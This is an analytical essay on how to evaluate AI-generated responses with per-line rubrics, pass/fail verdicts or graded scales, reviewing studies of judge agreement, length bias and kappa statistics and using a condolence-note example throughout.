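HealthBench, the set of medical conversations that Cole used, has 48,562 yes/no criteria written by physicians. Also in medical evaluation, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) replaced Likert ratings (graded scales with a label for each point) with adaptive yes/no rubrics.

*RubricsTree* (2026) assesses the answers of AI health assistants with a tree of yes/no criteria. It compares this approach with an existing method that scored each answer as a whole against general principles, using ratings from a panel of six experts as the reference. Agreement with the experts rose from an ICC of 0.291 to 0.876 for the scores, and from a kappa of 0.431 to 0.787 for individual criteria. The two methods differed in content as well as format, so some of the improvement probably came from more specific medical criteria, which an evaluator could also have put on a graded scale.

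Yes/no rubric criteria don't remove disagreement among experts. According to *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026), physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. On HealthBench's own measure, agreement between two physicians ranged from 55% to 75%, as did agreement between a model and a physician. The HealthBench paper attributes this partly to ambiguous criteria and conversations, but also to differences in risk tolerance and communication style. Better wording could reduce the ambiguity but not those differences.

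CheckEval scored the quality of writing with yes/no checklists, made by hand from criteria such as the fluency of a summary. The score was the share of "yes" answers. Later research reports that these checklists raise agreement.

*Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025) tested checklists more broadly, with mixed results. The researchers had GPT-4o write checklists by six methods and gave them to eight judges, ranging from small open models to GPT-4o. Each judge worked through a checklist before giving a final verdict. The researchers also tried using checklists only for responses on which a judge's verdicts had been inconsistent over ten runs.

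When the judges compared two responses, six of the eight were least accurate without a checklist. Using checklists selectively made a statistically significant difference in 20 of 48 combinations of judge and checklist method. When the judges scored one response at a time from 1 to 5, selective use made no significant difference in any combination, and half of the judges agreed least with people when they used the basic checklist.

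The second test may have been unable to show much benefit because the three experts who supplied its human scores agreed only weakly, with correlations of 0.353 on the easier tasks and 0.519 on the harder ones. Furuhashi and colleagues also found that many checklist lines with little relation to the human scores closely resembled lines written by people. Those lines may have described real requirements that the experts applied inconsistently when giving an overall score.

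### Partial credit on each line

A judge can also grade each line of a rubric on a scale instead of answering yes or no. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared true/false marks with scores from 0 to 10 on the lines of medical and scientific rubrics. They used the totals as rewards to train two small language models, then had a stronger model score the results.

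Training with 0–10 marks produced a higher-scoring model than training with true/false marks in 10 of 16 comparisons. It did so in seven of eight comparisons with the stronger of two training judges, GPT-OSS-20B, and in three of eight with the weaker, Qwen2.5 3B. Many of the differences were small. On HealthBench, for example, one model scored 0.164 after training with 0–10 marks and 0.158 with true/false marks, a gap smaller than the standard deviation of 0.014 across repeated true/false runs.

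The most likely reason for the gain is that graded lines produce fewer ties. The training method learns from differences between responses to the same prompt, so it learns nothing when all the responses get the same total. The 0–10 marks reduced ties in all eight settings, which fits Cole's advice to keep at least three grades.

Finer marks were not consistently more accurate. Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy as agreement with the majority verdict of three stronger models, though people might have judged differently. With GPT-OSS-20B, the 0–10 marks were less accurate in all four settings, even though training on them usually produced better models. The 0–10 marks were more stable in seven of eight settings, but a judge's written critique supported its mark less often.

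Judges that gave the mark before explaining it produced the best-trained model in 12 of 16 settings. Zhang and colleagues suggest that when a weak judge writes the explanation first, that explanation can lead it to a wrong mark.

Rao and Callison-Burch tested a rubric with different kinds of items on 100 synthetic chatbot conversations. Gemini 3 Flash matched the reference label for factual accuracy, a yes/no item, 87% of the time. On four items with ordered grades, including naturalness and helpfulness, it matched the reference grade exactly 38–58% of the time but was within one grade 85–93% of the time.

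Rao and Callison-Burch warn against concluding from this that yes/no lines are more reliable. The test had only one yes/no line, and matching one of two answers is easier than matching one of several. Naturalness had a higher kappa than factual accuracy (0.719 against 0.642), though the naturalness figure gives credit for near misses. An average over all the lines would have hidden the judge's trouble with one category. On a line about response length, the judge caught 70% of the responses that were too brief but only 14% of those that were too long.

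A line's subject can affect how often judges agree, even when the format stays the same. In another Autorubric test, two judges marked reports from AI research assistants on 931 yes/no lines. They disagreed on 27.9% of marks for lines about critical analysis, compared with 14–15% for lines about depth or listing the right items. Line 4 of the condolence rubric, on closeness, is more like critical analysis than checking a list.

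### Rubrics against comparisons

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) directly compares rubrics with pairwise preferences. It uses 30 tasks from a private collection of realistic legal work, including drafting a reply to a motion and explaining a merger agreement to a client. Legal experts had already written a rubric for each task, with points for substance, structure and style and deductions for faults such as invented facts or irrelevant material.

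The researchers needed drafts whose order of quality didn't depend on either method, so they had Claude Opus 4.6 write at three levels (*intermediate*, *good* and *excellent*) by changing the instructions on six qualities: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgement and nuance. They kept the differences modest. When GPT-5.4 compared drafts from neighbouring levels, it preferred the higher-level draft 67–69% of the time.

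Fifty-one lawyers, with a median of 10 years' experience, evaluated the drafts. For each task, a lawyer either scored three drafts with the rubric or compared all three pairs. This produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

| | Rubric scores | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order, averaged over tasks | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Individual judgements that match the intended order | 54.2% | 66.9% |
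| Tasks that put "good" above "intermediate" | 60% | 93% |
| Tasks that put "excellent" above "good" | 53% | 83% |
| Median time per judgement | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

The figures in the first row exaggerate how well one lawyer does, because they combine all the judgements on each task. There were about 17 comparisons of each pair of levels. If each comparison had a 66.9% chance of being right and errors were independent, the majority of 17 would be right about 93% of the time. Combining judgements helps rubric scores much less when the average score is the same at every level.

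That seems to have happened here. When the researchers checked the marks for each line, about three-quarters of the comparisons between drafts at different levels were ties. The lawyers' totals varied a lot, so the drafts hadn't all received high marks, but the variation had little to do with the intended levels.

For the lawyers, ignoring deductions raised the share of tasks in which "excellent" drafts scored above "intermediate" ones only from 57% to 63%, so deductions weren't the main cause. They mattered much more when GPT-5.4 applied the rubrics, where ignoring them raised the share from 37% to 83%. GPT-5.4 awarded an average of 9.4, 9.9 and 10.3 positive points to the three levels in ascending order, but deducted 1.9, 2.3 and 3.0. This left totals of 7.5, 7.6 and 7.3, with the excellent drafts lowest.

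All eight language models tested did better with comparisons than with rubrics, and some recovered the intended order better than the lawyers did. Claude Opus 4.8 matched that order in 89% of comparisons, but in only 46.5% of cases when it used the rubrics.

The better draft was also the longer one in 99.3% of comparisons, so a lawyer who always chose the longer draft would have scored almost perfectly. To test the effect of length, Yang and colleagues generated new versions of the weaker drafts that were longer than the excellent ones, and had 12 of the lawyers judge 300 of their earlier pairs again with these longer versions. The excellent draft's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

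Their model of this assumes that extra length helps an excellent draft as much as being shorter hurts it:

50 + other qualities + length = 70.3

50 + other qualities − length = 43.7

Length then accounts for 13.3 percentage points and the other qualities for 7.0, so about 66% of the original advantage over chance was associated with length. With drafts of equal length, the win rate would be 57%. That isn't far above the rubrics' 54.2%, although the two figures cover different sets of pairs. The lawyers weren't necessarily biased, since a longer legal draft may cover more of what the client needs.

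The rubrics may also have suited the test badly. The researchers examined five of them and found that 80% of the lines matched one of the six qualities, usually completeness. A rubric with more lines on nuance and judgement might have done better. Rubric-like scoring also doesn't always do this much worse. In Walland and Benton's study of English essays, three quick grades predicted another mark as well as ten comparisons did.

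The study is strong evidence that an expert-written rubric can miss differences that experts notice when they see two drafts together, but weaker evidence about how many of those differences are differences in quality. Comparisons also can't show a writer what to fix, and Yang and colleagues suggest using a rubric to guide them.

### A rubric for each social situation

Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *APRiL*, built rubrics for social judgement itself. Their benchmark has 2,196 Chinese-language situations involving hints, power differences, manners, conflict, unfairness or requests for support. A model first analyses the situation and, in a separate task, writes a reply. Each situation has its own rubric, with an average of 4.9 score points and 4.0 deduction points for the reply. A language model decides which points apply, with no partial credit:

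score = 100 × (score points matched − deductions triggered) / score points available

In one situation, a salesperson asks a colleague, Wang Lei, for an introduction to someone at a client company. Wang Lei usually answers quickly, but this time he takes half a day, mentions staff changes and sends a link to the client's official web form. He is probably declining without saying so. A reply from DeepSeek-V4-Flash thanks him for the link and immediately asks him to have a private word with the client anyway. It matches one of four score points and triggers one deduction, so it scores 0. Another reply accepts the official process but says the salesperson may ask him to make enquiries later. It matches two points and triggers one deduction, so it scores 25.

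For a set of replies, Lan and colleagues add up all the points before dividing, and replace a negative result with zero only at the end. Suppose one reply matches all four of its points, while another matches none of its four and triggers two deductions. Scoring them separately gives 100% and 0%, an average of 50%. The pooled formula gives (4 − 2)/8, or 25%, because the second reply's deductions cancel part of the first reply's score. This suits an evaluator who thinks that one offensive reply can undo the benefit of a tactful one.

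Which model ranks first depends on one rule about length. A reply longer than the background and dialogue combined gets an extra deduction, and about 44% of GPT-5.1's replies were that long. The rule lowered its score from 46.6 to 37.7, while Gemini 3.8 Flash lost only half a point and ranked first with 42.9. Lan and colleagues justify the rule by citing research in which users preferred concise answers, but they chose the size of the deduction, and a smaller one could have left GPT-5.1 in first place.

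Separate rubrics for analysis and reply show a gap between the two that an overall score would hide. In another situation, a former roommate asks whether it's worth quitting a job to study abroad, then insists that he is only asking for a friend. GPT-5.1 scored 100 for its analysis, which noted that he was probably talking about himself, but 0 for its reply, which told him so directly. Across all the models, analyses averaged 68.2 and replies 27.3.

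Three people independently marked replies to 40 situations and agreed moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.596 for score points and 0.515 for deductions. The main judge's total scores correlated at 0.874 with the average human scores. Totals can agree better than individual marks because some disagreements cancel out, so a high correlation for totals doesn't mean the judge is right about any particular fault.

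Four Chinese adults also completed 110 of the situations, and the same judge scored their answers. Their replies scored only 3.7 points above the average commercial model's, and their analyses scored 30.2 points below. Lan and colleagues suggest that the participants may have understood more than they wrote down, while the rubric credits only what an answer states explicitly. If so, the analysis scores partly measure how thoroughly people write down what they notice.

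### What the parts leave out

The condolence rubric has a similar problem, because no line covers the tone of the whole sentence. One version of an earlier example reads, "Dear Ms Marsh, please be advised that I was sorry to learn of your father's death." It names the death, expresses sympathy, uses a suitable form of address, claims no closeness, and contains no joke and no request. It therefore scores 6 out of 6, the same as note A, although its tone is wrong and the anchored scale gave such wording a 3.

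The evaluator could add a line against official-sounding language, but other cold or insincere notes would still pass. A line such as "sounds sincere" would catch more of them, but it is an overall judgement of tone, so it would bring back the disagreement the rubric was meant to reduce.

Parts that are acceptable alone can clash when combined. "Dear Ms Marsh" suits a reserved note and "I'm so sorry about your dad" suits a warm one, but together they may sound odd. An additive rubric misses this unless it has a line about the combination, and a rubric with six lines has 15 possible pairs to consider. The weight a line deserves can also depend on the setting. A joke that loses a new employee 2 points might be the kindest part of a note from Marsh's oldest friend. APRiL uses a new rubric for each situation to account for this, which takes far more work.

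A response can also meet the literal terms of a rubric but fail the rubric's purpose. In an AI safety project, a judge had instructions to look for false claims about a particular subject. One response discussed a different subject. The judge noted that the response had failed to address the query, but passed it because it made no claims about the specified subject that could be false.

Rubrics that only deduct points are prone to this mistake. In Autorubric, such a rubric starts at full marks and subtracts points for each fault, so a blank page would get a perfect score on lines 5 and 6. The positive lines prevent that here. More generally, an evaluator can use the first line to check whether the response does what the user asked, and score the other lines only if it does.

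A judge that follows the wording too closely will often undercount failures, but it can also count failures that aren't there. "Please let me know if there is anything I can do" is a conventional kindness, but read literally, it asks Marsh for something, so the response would lose 4 points under line 6. Changing line 6 to "asks her to do something for the writer's benefit" fixes that case, but the evaluator can't foresee every case like it.

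### Clearer lines and shared mistakes

One way to find bad lines is to try the rubric on several different responses. *RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes four defects that this can reveal. For condolence notes, a line requiring the father's name would be *unfair* if the user doesn't know it. The tie between note A and the "please be advised" note shows that the rubric is *incomplete*. A line that every note passes is *non-discriminating*, though it may still be worth keeping if it guards against something serious. A line that gets different marks each time a judge reads the same note may be *uncheckable*.

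The researchers used a language model to build and repair rubrics for spreadsheet tasks in this way. The repaired rubrics passed 29.5% of wrong spreadsheets, compared with 42.6% for rubrics that the same model wrote from the task description and the original file. The repaired rubrics failed none of the 190 spreadsheets that the benchmark's own checker accepted. Some of the advantage came from also showing the rubric writer how a correct solution changed the original file, which isn't possible for a condolence note. Comparing attempts can make a rubric worse. In some cases, all the models made the same mistake and the repaired rubric accepted it.

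The usual argument for rubrics is that clear criteria help judges agree. The results for RubricsTree and CheckEval support this, as does Röttger and colleagues' experiment with detailed guidelines.

But agreement may come from something other than the rubric's individual lines. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had six model judges mark answers to 12 exam questions, first with a full rubric and then with parts of it removed. Removing the criteria and grade descriptions but keeping the official answer barely changed agreement (ICC 0.880 before, 0.888 after). Removing the official answer as well lowered the ICC to 0.628 and raised the average score by 7.4% of full marks. A condolence note has no official answer, so a rubric for one would lack the part whose removal reduced agreement most in Lin's test.

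Judges can also agree with one another and be wrong. Han and Kim's clearer rubrics raised agreement among models without bringing them detectably closer to experts. In a larger study, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave identical rubrics to three current language models and to Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities without writing text. On all seven datasets with graded lines, the four judges agreed with one another more than with human ratings. On one set of chatbot answers, average weighted kappa was 0.66 between judges and 0.31 between judges and people.

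The judges also made the same mistakes. When Jev was most confident and wrong, the language models gave the same answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. An evaluator who treated their agreement as confirmation would have been most confident in some of the worst marks.

Some of the gap may come from different instructions. On the datasets with graded lines, the judges read rubrics that Rao and Callison-Burch had written, while the human raters had followed each dataset's original guidelines. On six of the seven, Jev and all three language models also gave lower grades than people did, which could happen if the raters shared unwritten habits of leniency. Helen Marsh might likewise forgive a nervous new employee's clumsy phrase, even though it loses the note a point on line 4.

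## When pass/fail is the better instrument, and how to compare formats fairly

The "please be advised" note earned full marks on the condolence rubric, but a judge asked only whether to send it to Helen Marsh would probably say no. An overall verdict can reflect a tone that no rubric line describes, or two phrases that clash. It also matches the user's decision, which is whether to send the note.

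### The case for one verdict

A grade can put off the decision about whether a response is good enough. If judges give a third of a company's notes a 3, somebody has to decide later whether a 3 is good enough to send, perhaps without reading the notes. A pass/fail question makes the judges decide while they have the note in front of them. It also exposes disagreement about what counts as failure, because two judges who would both give a note a 3 may reach different verdicts when they have to pass or fail it.

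Hamel Husain, who writes about evaluating AI products, recommends yes/no verdicts over 1–5 scores. In Willison's (2024) summary of the method, one expert in the field answers "Did the AI achieve the desired outcome?" for each response and writes a critique explaining the answer. For note B, the expert might write that "I've been thinking of you all week" claims a friendship that two meetings can't support. The critique keeps some of the detail the verdict loses and shows the writer what to change.

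Husain prefers one expert to several because one person's verdicts are more consistent. Relying on one expert suits a company with a house style, but it hides disagreement about social criteria. If the expert dislikes first names at work, B fails, and nobody learns that six of ten panellists would have accepted it. The advice also comes from experience rather than a controlled test, and an expert could write the same critiques alongside grades.

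### Qualities that people see as present or absent

People may see some social qualities as simply present or absent. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) concluded in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* that people mostly see "reasonableness" this way. For the study, professional script writers wrote everyday conversations, such as a gym owner helping a client choose a trainer. At each turn, language models wrote their own version of the next message, and five people judged each version. The judges rated how closely it matched the writer's message, using a five-point scale for content and a three-point scale for style. They answered only yes or no on whether it was a reasonable way to continue the conversation.

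The researchers chose these scales after a pilot study in which they tried finer grades and pairwise comparisons for reasonableness. Annotators struggled to rank one reasonable reply consistently above another, and the researchers concluded that forcing a choice added noise and reduced agreement. Participants also found five grades of style more confusing than five grades of content, so the researchers reduced the style scale to three grades.

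Subasic and colleagues give no agreement figures for the pilot, so the size of the difference is unknown. Their instructions also make reasonableness look less like a single yes/no quality, because annotators could fail a reply for being too wordy, incoherent, rude, inappropriate in tone or unhelpful. Most of these are matters of degree, so an annotator who answers "no" has applied a cutpoint to at least one of them.

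In the main study, every model except a baseline that gave random replies scored well above 80% of the maximum for reasonableness. Those scores barely differed between models, while scores for content and style differed clearly. The researchers therefore treat reasonableness as a sanity check and a filter for odd replies. Pass/fail works well for that purpose, but it can't show which of several competent assistants writes best.

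The study also offers some evidence that language models judge better with a yes/no question. On the main dataset, yes/no answers about content correlated with people's ratings at 0.40, compared with 0.26 for 1–5 scores. Across two criteria and three datasets, yes/no did better in five of six comparisons, but in only two of six when the models also had to explain their answers. The wording of the prompts may explain this reversal, because the yes/no prompt with an explanation had models judge whether a reply seemed natural and human, while the other prompts had them judge whether it matched the writer's reply.

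Another result overstates the advantage of yes/no judging. When most but not all of the annotators agreed, the yes/no judge matched the majority's answer 80% of the time and the 1–5 judge 38%. Random guessing would match 50% and 20% of the time, respectively. Yes/no is still ahead after allowing for chance, but the comparison gives the 1–5 judge no credit for being one grade away.

### Two teams that switched to yes/no

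*Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), from the Language Technologies Unit at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, gives a practical reason for using fewer grades. The team wanted its rubrics for a language-model judge to describe every grade, but for some criteria they found five levels so fine that even experts would struggle to tell them apart.

They switched to yes/no for mathematical correctness, for whether an answer was relevant, and for whether a paraphrase was grammatical and complete. They kept five grades for the coherence of a story's ending and the fluency of a translation, which are closer to social fit. Not all the yes/no criteria were naturally binary. A paraphrase can preserve most of a sentence's meaning, but under the rubric it passes only if it "fully conveys" that meaning. They solved this by putting the cutpoint at one end of the scale, where it was easy to describe.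 They didn't measure whether the change improved the judge's accuracy.

Wu describes a similar choice in *Turbocharging Customer Support Chatbot Development with LLM-Based Automated Evaluation*, a June 2025 post from the grocery-delivery company Instacart. Instacart's judge marks each support conversation against a list of true/false criteria and combines the results into a total. Wu reports that this was more consistent than a 1–10 scale, agreed better with people and needed less work on the prompts. The post is a company's account of its own system and gives no figures for the comparison. Its findings support yes/no criteria within a rubric more directly than they support a single overall verdict.

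Instacart's judge was almost perfectly accurate on professionalism, which covered tone and politeness. Conciseness was much harder to judge, because people's preferences differed and the models favoured shorter answers than people did, so the company kept it only as a rough check for large changes. One standard of politeness may be enough for a support chatbot, which has much the same relationship with every customer, but an assistant needs several if it writes condolence notes to managers, old friends and neighbours.

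### Why raw agreement favours fewer options

Merging grades can make two judges appear more reliable without changing any of their judgements. In this invented example, two judges grade 100 condolence notes on the anchored five-point scale. Each cell shows how many notes received that combination of grades.

| Judge 1's grade | Judge 2: 1 | Judge 2: 2 | Judge 2: 3 | Judge 2: 4 | Judge 2: 5 | Total |
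|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 7 | 1 | 20 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 20 | 10 | 38 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 17 | 28 |
| Total | 4 | 10 | 20 | 38 | 28 | 100 |

The judges give the same grade to 2 + 3 + 8 + 20 + 17 = 50 notes, so exact agreement is 50%. They differ by one grade on 46 notes and by two grades on 4. The most common form of weighted kappa squares these gaps:

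weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared gap / average squared gap expected by chance)

The average squared gap is (46 × 1 + 4 × 4) / 100 = 0.62. If the judges had assigned the same totals of each grade at random, it would have been 2.36. Weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 0.62/2.36, or 0.74.

Now suppose the evaluator passes every note with a grade of 3 or more.

| | Judge 2 passes | Judge 2 fails | Total |
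|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 passes | 81 | 5 | 86 |
| Judge 1 fails | 5 | 9 | 14 |
| Total | 86 | 14 | 100 |

Agreement rises from 50% to 90% because 40 of the 50 disagreements disappear, including all 20 between a 4 and a 5. But each judge passes 86% of the notes, so the judges would agree 0.86² + 0.14² = 76% of the time by chance. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.76) / (1 − 0.76), or 0.58, lower than the weighted kappa of 0.74.

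The two kappas are comparable here because each judge used each grade as often as the other did. In that case, squared-weight kappa equals the ordinary correlation between the grades, and plain kappa equals the correlation between the verdicts. The cutoff lowered the correlation from 0.74 to 0.58. Unlike the test by Verma and colleagues, this example applies the same cutoff to every note without consulting a correct answer.

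Other cutoffs give different results from the same grades.

| Lowest passing grade | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96% | 0.48 |
| 3 | 90% | 0.58 |
| 4 | 82% | 0.60 |
| 5 | 78% | 0.45 |

The cutoff with the highest agreement has one of the lowest kappas, because almost every note passes. No cutoff reaches 0.74.

Plain kappa gives no credit for near misses, so its apparent rise from 0.31 when the five grades are merged is weak evidence for pass/fail. In *Balancing Usefulness and Naturalness* (2026), a study of code-review comments, a language model and human raters scored 100 comments from 1 to 10. Plain kappa was 0.85 for relevance, 0.76 for conciseness and 0.64 for clarity. Weighted kappa, which does credit near misses, was substantially higher on all three.

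A collapsed table can't show how judges would behave if asked for a verdict directly. They might think harder about the boundary, or put it somewhere else. Testing that requires collecting a separate set of verdicts.

### Statistics that repeat each other, and judges that abstain

Reporting several statistics can also make an evaluation of pass/fail verdicts look better supported than it is. Rao and Callison-Burch show that Pearson's, Spearman's and Kendall's correlations, the phi coefficient and the Matthews correlation coefficient are always equal for two sets of binary verdicts, provided that each set contains both passes and fails. Reporting more than one of them therefore adds no evidence. In the collapsed example, all five are 0.58.

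Kappa equals the other five when the two judges have the same pass rate and is closer to zero when they don't, so a gap between kappa and the others means one judge is stricter. The gap can be very small, though. In one of the paper's examples, a person passes 50 of 100 items and a model passes 60, yet kappa is 0.400 and phi is 0.408. An evaluator would notice the difference in strictness far more easily by comparing the pass rates.

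Abstentions complicate matters further. Rao and Callison-Burch apply three common ways of handling "cannot assess" answers to the same 100 pairs of judgements.

| Handling of "cannot assess" | Pairs counted | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out the pair | 70 | 71% | 0.42 |
| Count it as a fail | 100 | 70% | 0.39 |
| Keep it as a third answer | 100 | 60% | 0.37 |

The three results measure different things. Leaving out abstentions shows how well the judges agree when both give a verdict, which may be mostly on easy notes. Counting abstentions as fails suits a company that sends nothing without a clear pass. Keeping abstention as a third answer shows whether the judges agree about when they lack information. An evaluator should choose the method that fits the intended use and report how often each judge abstains.

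### Consistent judges that are wrong

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 language-model judges on three benchmarks and collected about 541,000 judgements. Most of these were choices between two responses rather than pass/fail verdicts, but the same statistical problems can affect either format.

On MT-Bench, which uses human preferences between chatbot answers, exact agreement was 34 to 41 percentage points higher than kappa for every judge. GPT-5.4, for example, had 83.6% agreement and a kappa of 0.457. Chance agreement, which Norman and colleagues give as the reason for the gap, can explain only part of it. With three equally likely answers (first, second or tie), correcting 83.6% for chance would give a kappa of about 0.75. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from ties, because the agreement figure leaves out items that people called a tie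 and kappa includes them. On RewardBench, which has no ties in its labels, GPT-5.4 had 94.0% agreement and a kappa of 0.879, almost exactly what correcting for chance would give.

Qwen 3 8B had a test–retest reliability of 0.992 on MT-Bench, the highest of the judges tested for consistency. But when it saw each pair in both orders, it favoured one position about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for a judge with no position bias. On JudgeBench, whose questions have objectively correct answers, its kappa was only 0.289.

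A judge's ranking also depended on the benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench. Norman and colleagues recommend correcting for chance, swapping the order of responses and running each test at least three times. They also recommend using at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correctness, and checking highly repeatable judges for position bias before calling them reliable.

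### A fair comparison of formats

A fair test of pass/fail against a five-point scale would use the same notes, judges and criterion for both formats, because the choice of criterion can easily affect the results more than the choice of format. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond to people with psychosis, a panel of three language models judged responses on several criteria. The panel's kappa with the human consensus ranged from 0.34 on one criterion to 0.97 on another.

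The instructions should be equally good in both formats. If the graded scale describes all five levels, the pass/fail instructions should describe the boundary between pass and fail with similar care. Half of the judges should start with verdicts and half with grades, with enough time between sessions to forget individual notes, as in the study by Li and colleagues.

The two formats should also get equal judging time, since a verdict may be quicker to give. Suppose a verdict takes 20 seconds and a grade takes 30, so judges can give 1,800 verdicts or 1,200 grades in ten hours. By the earlier estimates of how much information a cutoff keeps, 1,800 verdicts at a 50% pass rate provide as much information about the average note as 1,146 exact scores. The 1,200 grades are equivalent to at most 1,104 exact scores, so pass/fail is slightly more informative. If 84% of the notes pass, the verdicts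 are equivalent to only about 790 exact scores, and the grades are more informative. Real timings would have to come from the test itself.

Each judge should see at least some notes twice in each format, so that the evaluator can separate a judge's own inconsistency from disagreement between judges. To compare the formats on the same task, the evaluator should convert the grades to pass/fail with a cutoff chosen before seeing the results, then calculate kappa for both sets of verdicts. A second comparison could test how well judges rank pairs of notes using each format. Pass/fail will produce many ties, which matter if the user wants the best of several drafts rather than just to avoid a bad one.

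Neither format should supply the standard used to compare them. If that standard is another set of pass/fail verdicts, pass/fail has an unfair advantage. For condolence notes, the evaluator could ask bereaved managers how comfortable they would feel receiving each note, and see which format predicts their answers better. Walland and Benton's study of essay marking also used an outside check.

The evaluator also needs to know whether any difference could be due to chance. One way to check is to recalculate the result on many random samples of the data. Rao and Callison-Burch advise sampling whole items rather than individual verdicts, because mistakes about the same item tend to occur together. Treating 20 verdicts on one note as if they came from 20 different notes would make the result look more certain than it is.

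### Grading first and setting the cutoff later

An evaluator who needs a pass/fail decision can still collect grades first. The cutoff can then depend on the costs of the two possible errors, sending a note that makes the recipient uncomfortable and blocking one that would have been fine. If p is the chance that a note is unsuitable, sending it has the lower expected cost when:

p < cost of blocking a suitable note / (cost of blocking a suitable note + cost of sending an unsuitable one)

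Suppose a company sends notes without anyone reading them first, and decides that sending an unsuitable note does nine times as much harm as blocking a suitable one. It should send a note only if the chance that the note is unsuitable is below 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. If users read each draft before sending it, they will catch some of the bad ones. The company might then treat passing an unsuitable draft as only three times as harmful as blocking a suitable one, which raises the limit to 1/(1 + 3), or 25%.

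To apply the rule, the company needs to know how often notes at each grade prove unsuitable. Imagine that it asks recipients about 1,000 notes:

| Grade | Notes | Unsuitable |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 280 | 7 (2.5%) |
| 4 | 380 | 19 (5%) |
| 3 | 200 | 40 (20%) |
| 2 | 100 | 70 (70%) |
| 1 | 40 | 38 (95%) |

The next table shows the total cost of each cutoff, counting a needless block as 1.

| Lowest grade sent | Unsuitable notes sent | Suitable notes blocked | Cost if sending one costs 9 | Cost if sending one costs 3 |
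|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 553 | 616 | 574 |
| 4 | 26 | 192 | **426** | 270 |
| 3 | 66 | 32 | 626 | **230** |
| 2 | 136 | 2 | 1,226 | 410 |

The company should send only notes graded 4 or 5 when nobody checks them, and can add those graded 3 when users read them first. The judges don't have to regrade anything when the rule changes. If they had only passed or failed each note, with a cutoff at 3, the company couldn't have separated the 3s from the 4s when it needed a stricter rule.

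This flexibility isn't always worth paying for. The company has to write descriptions for five grades, train judges to use them and ask enough recipients to estimate the share of unsuitable notes at each grade. If it will only use one cutoff and the costs are unlikely to change, it could spend that money judging more notes. Grades also add little when nearly every note is clearly good or clearly bad, or when the criterion is close to a yes/no question. Chronologic kept pass/fail for the 520 questions on which its judge made few errors.

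A company could also use three outcomes: send, block and ask a person. The judge would then need to describe only two boundaries, and people would spend their time on notes like B instead of rereading every note like A.
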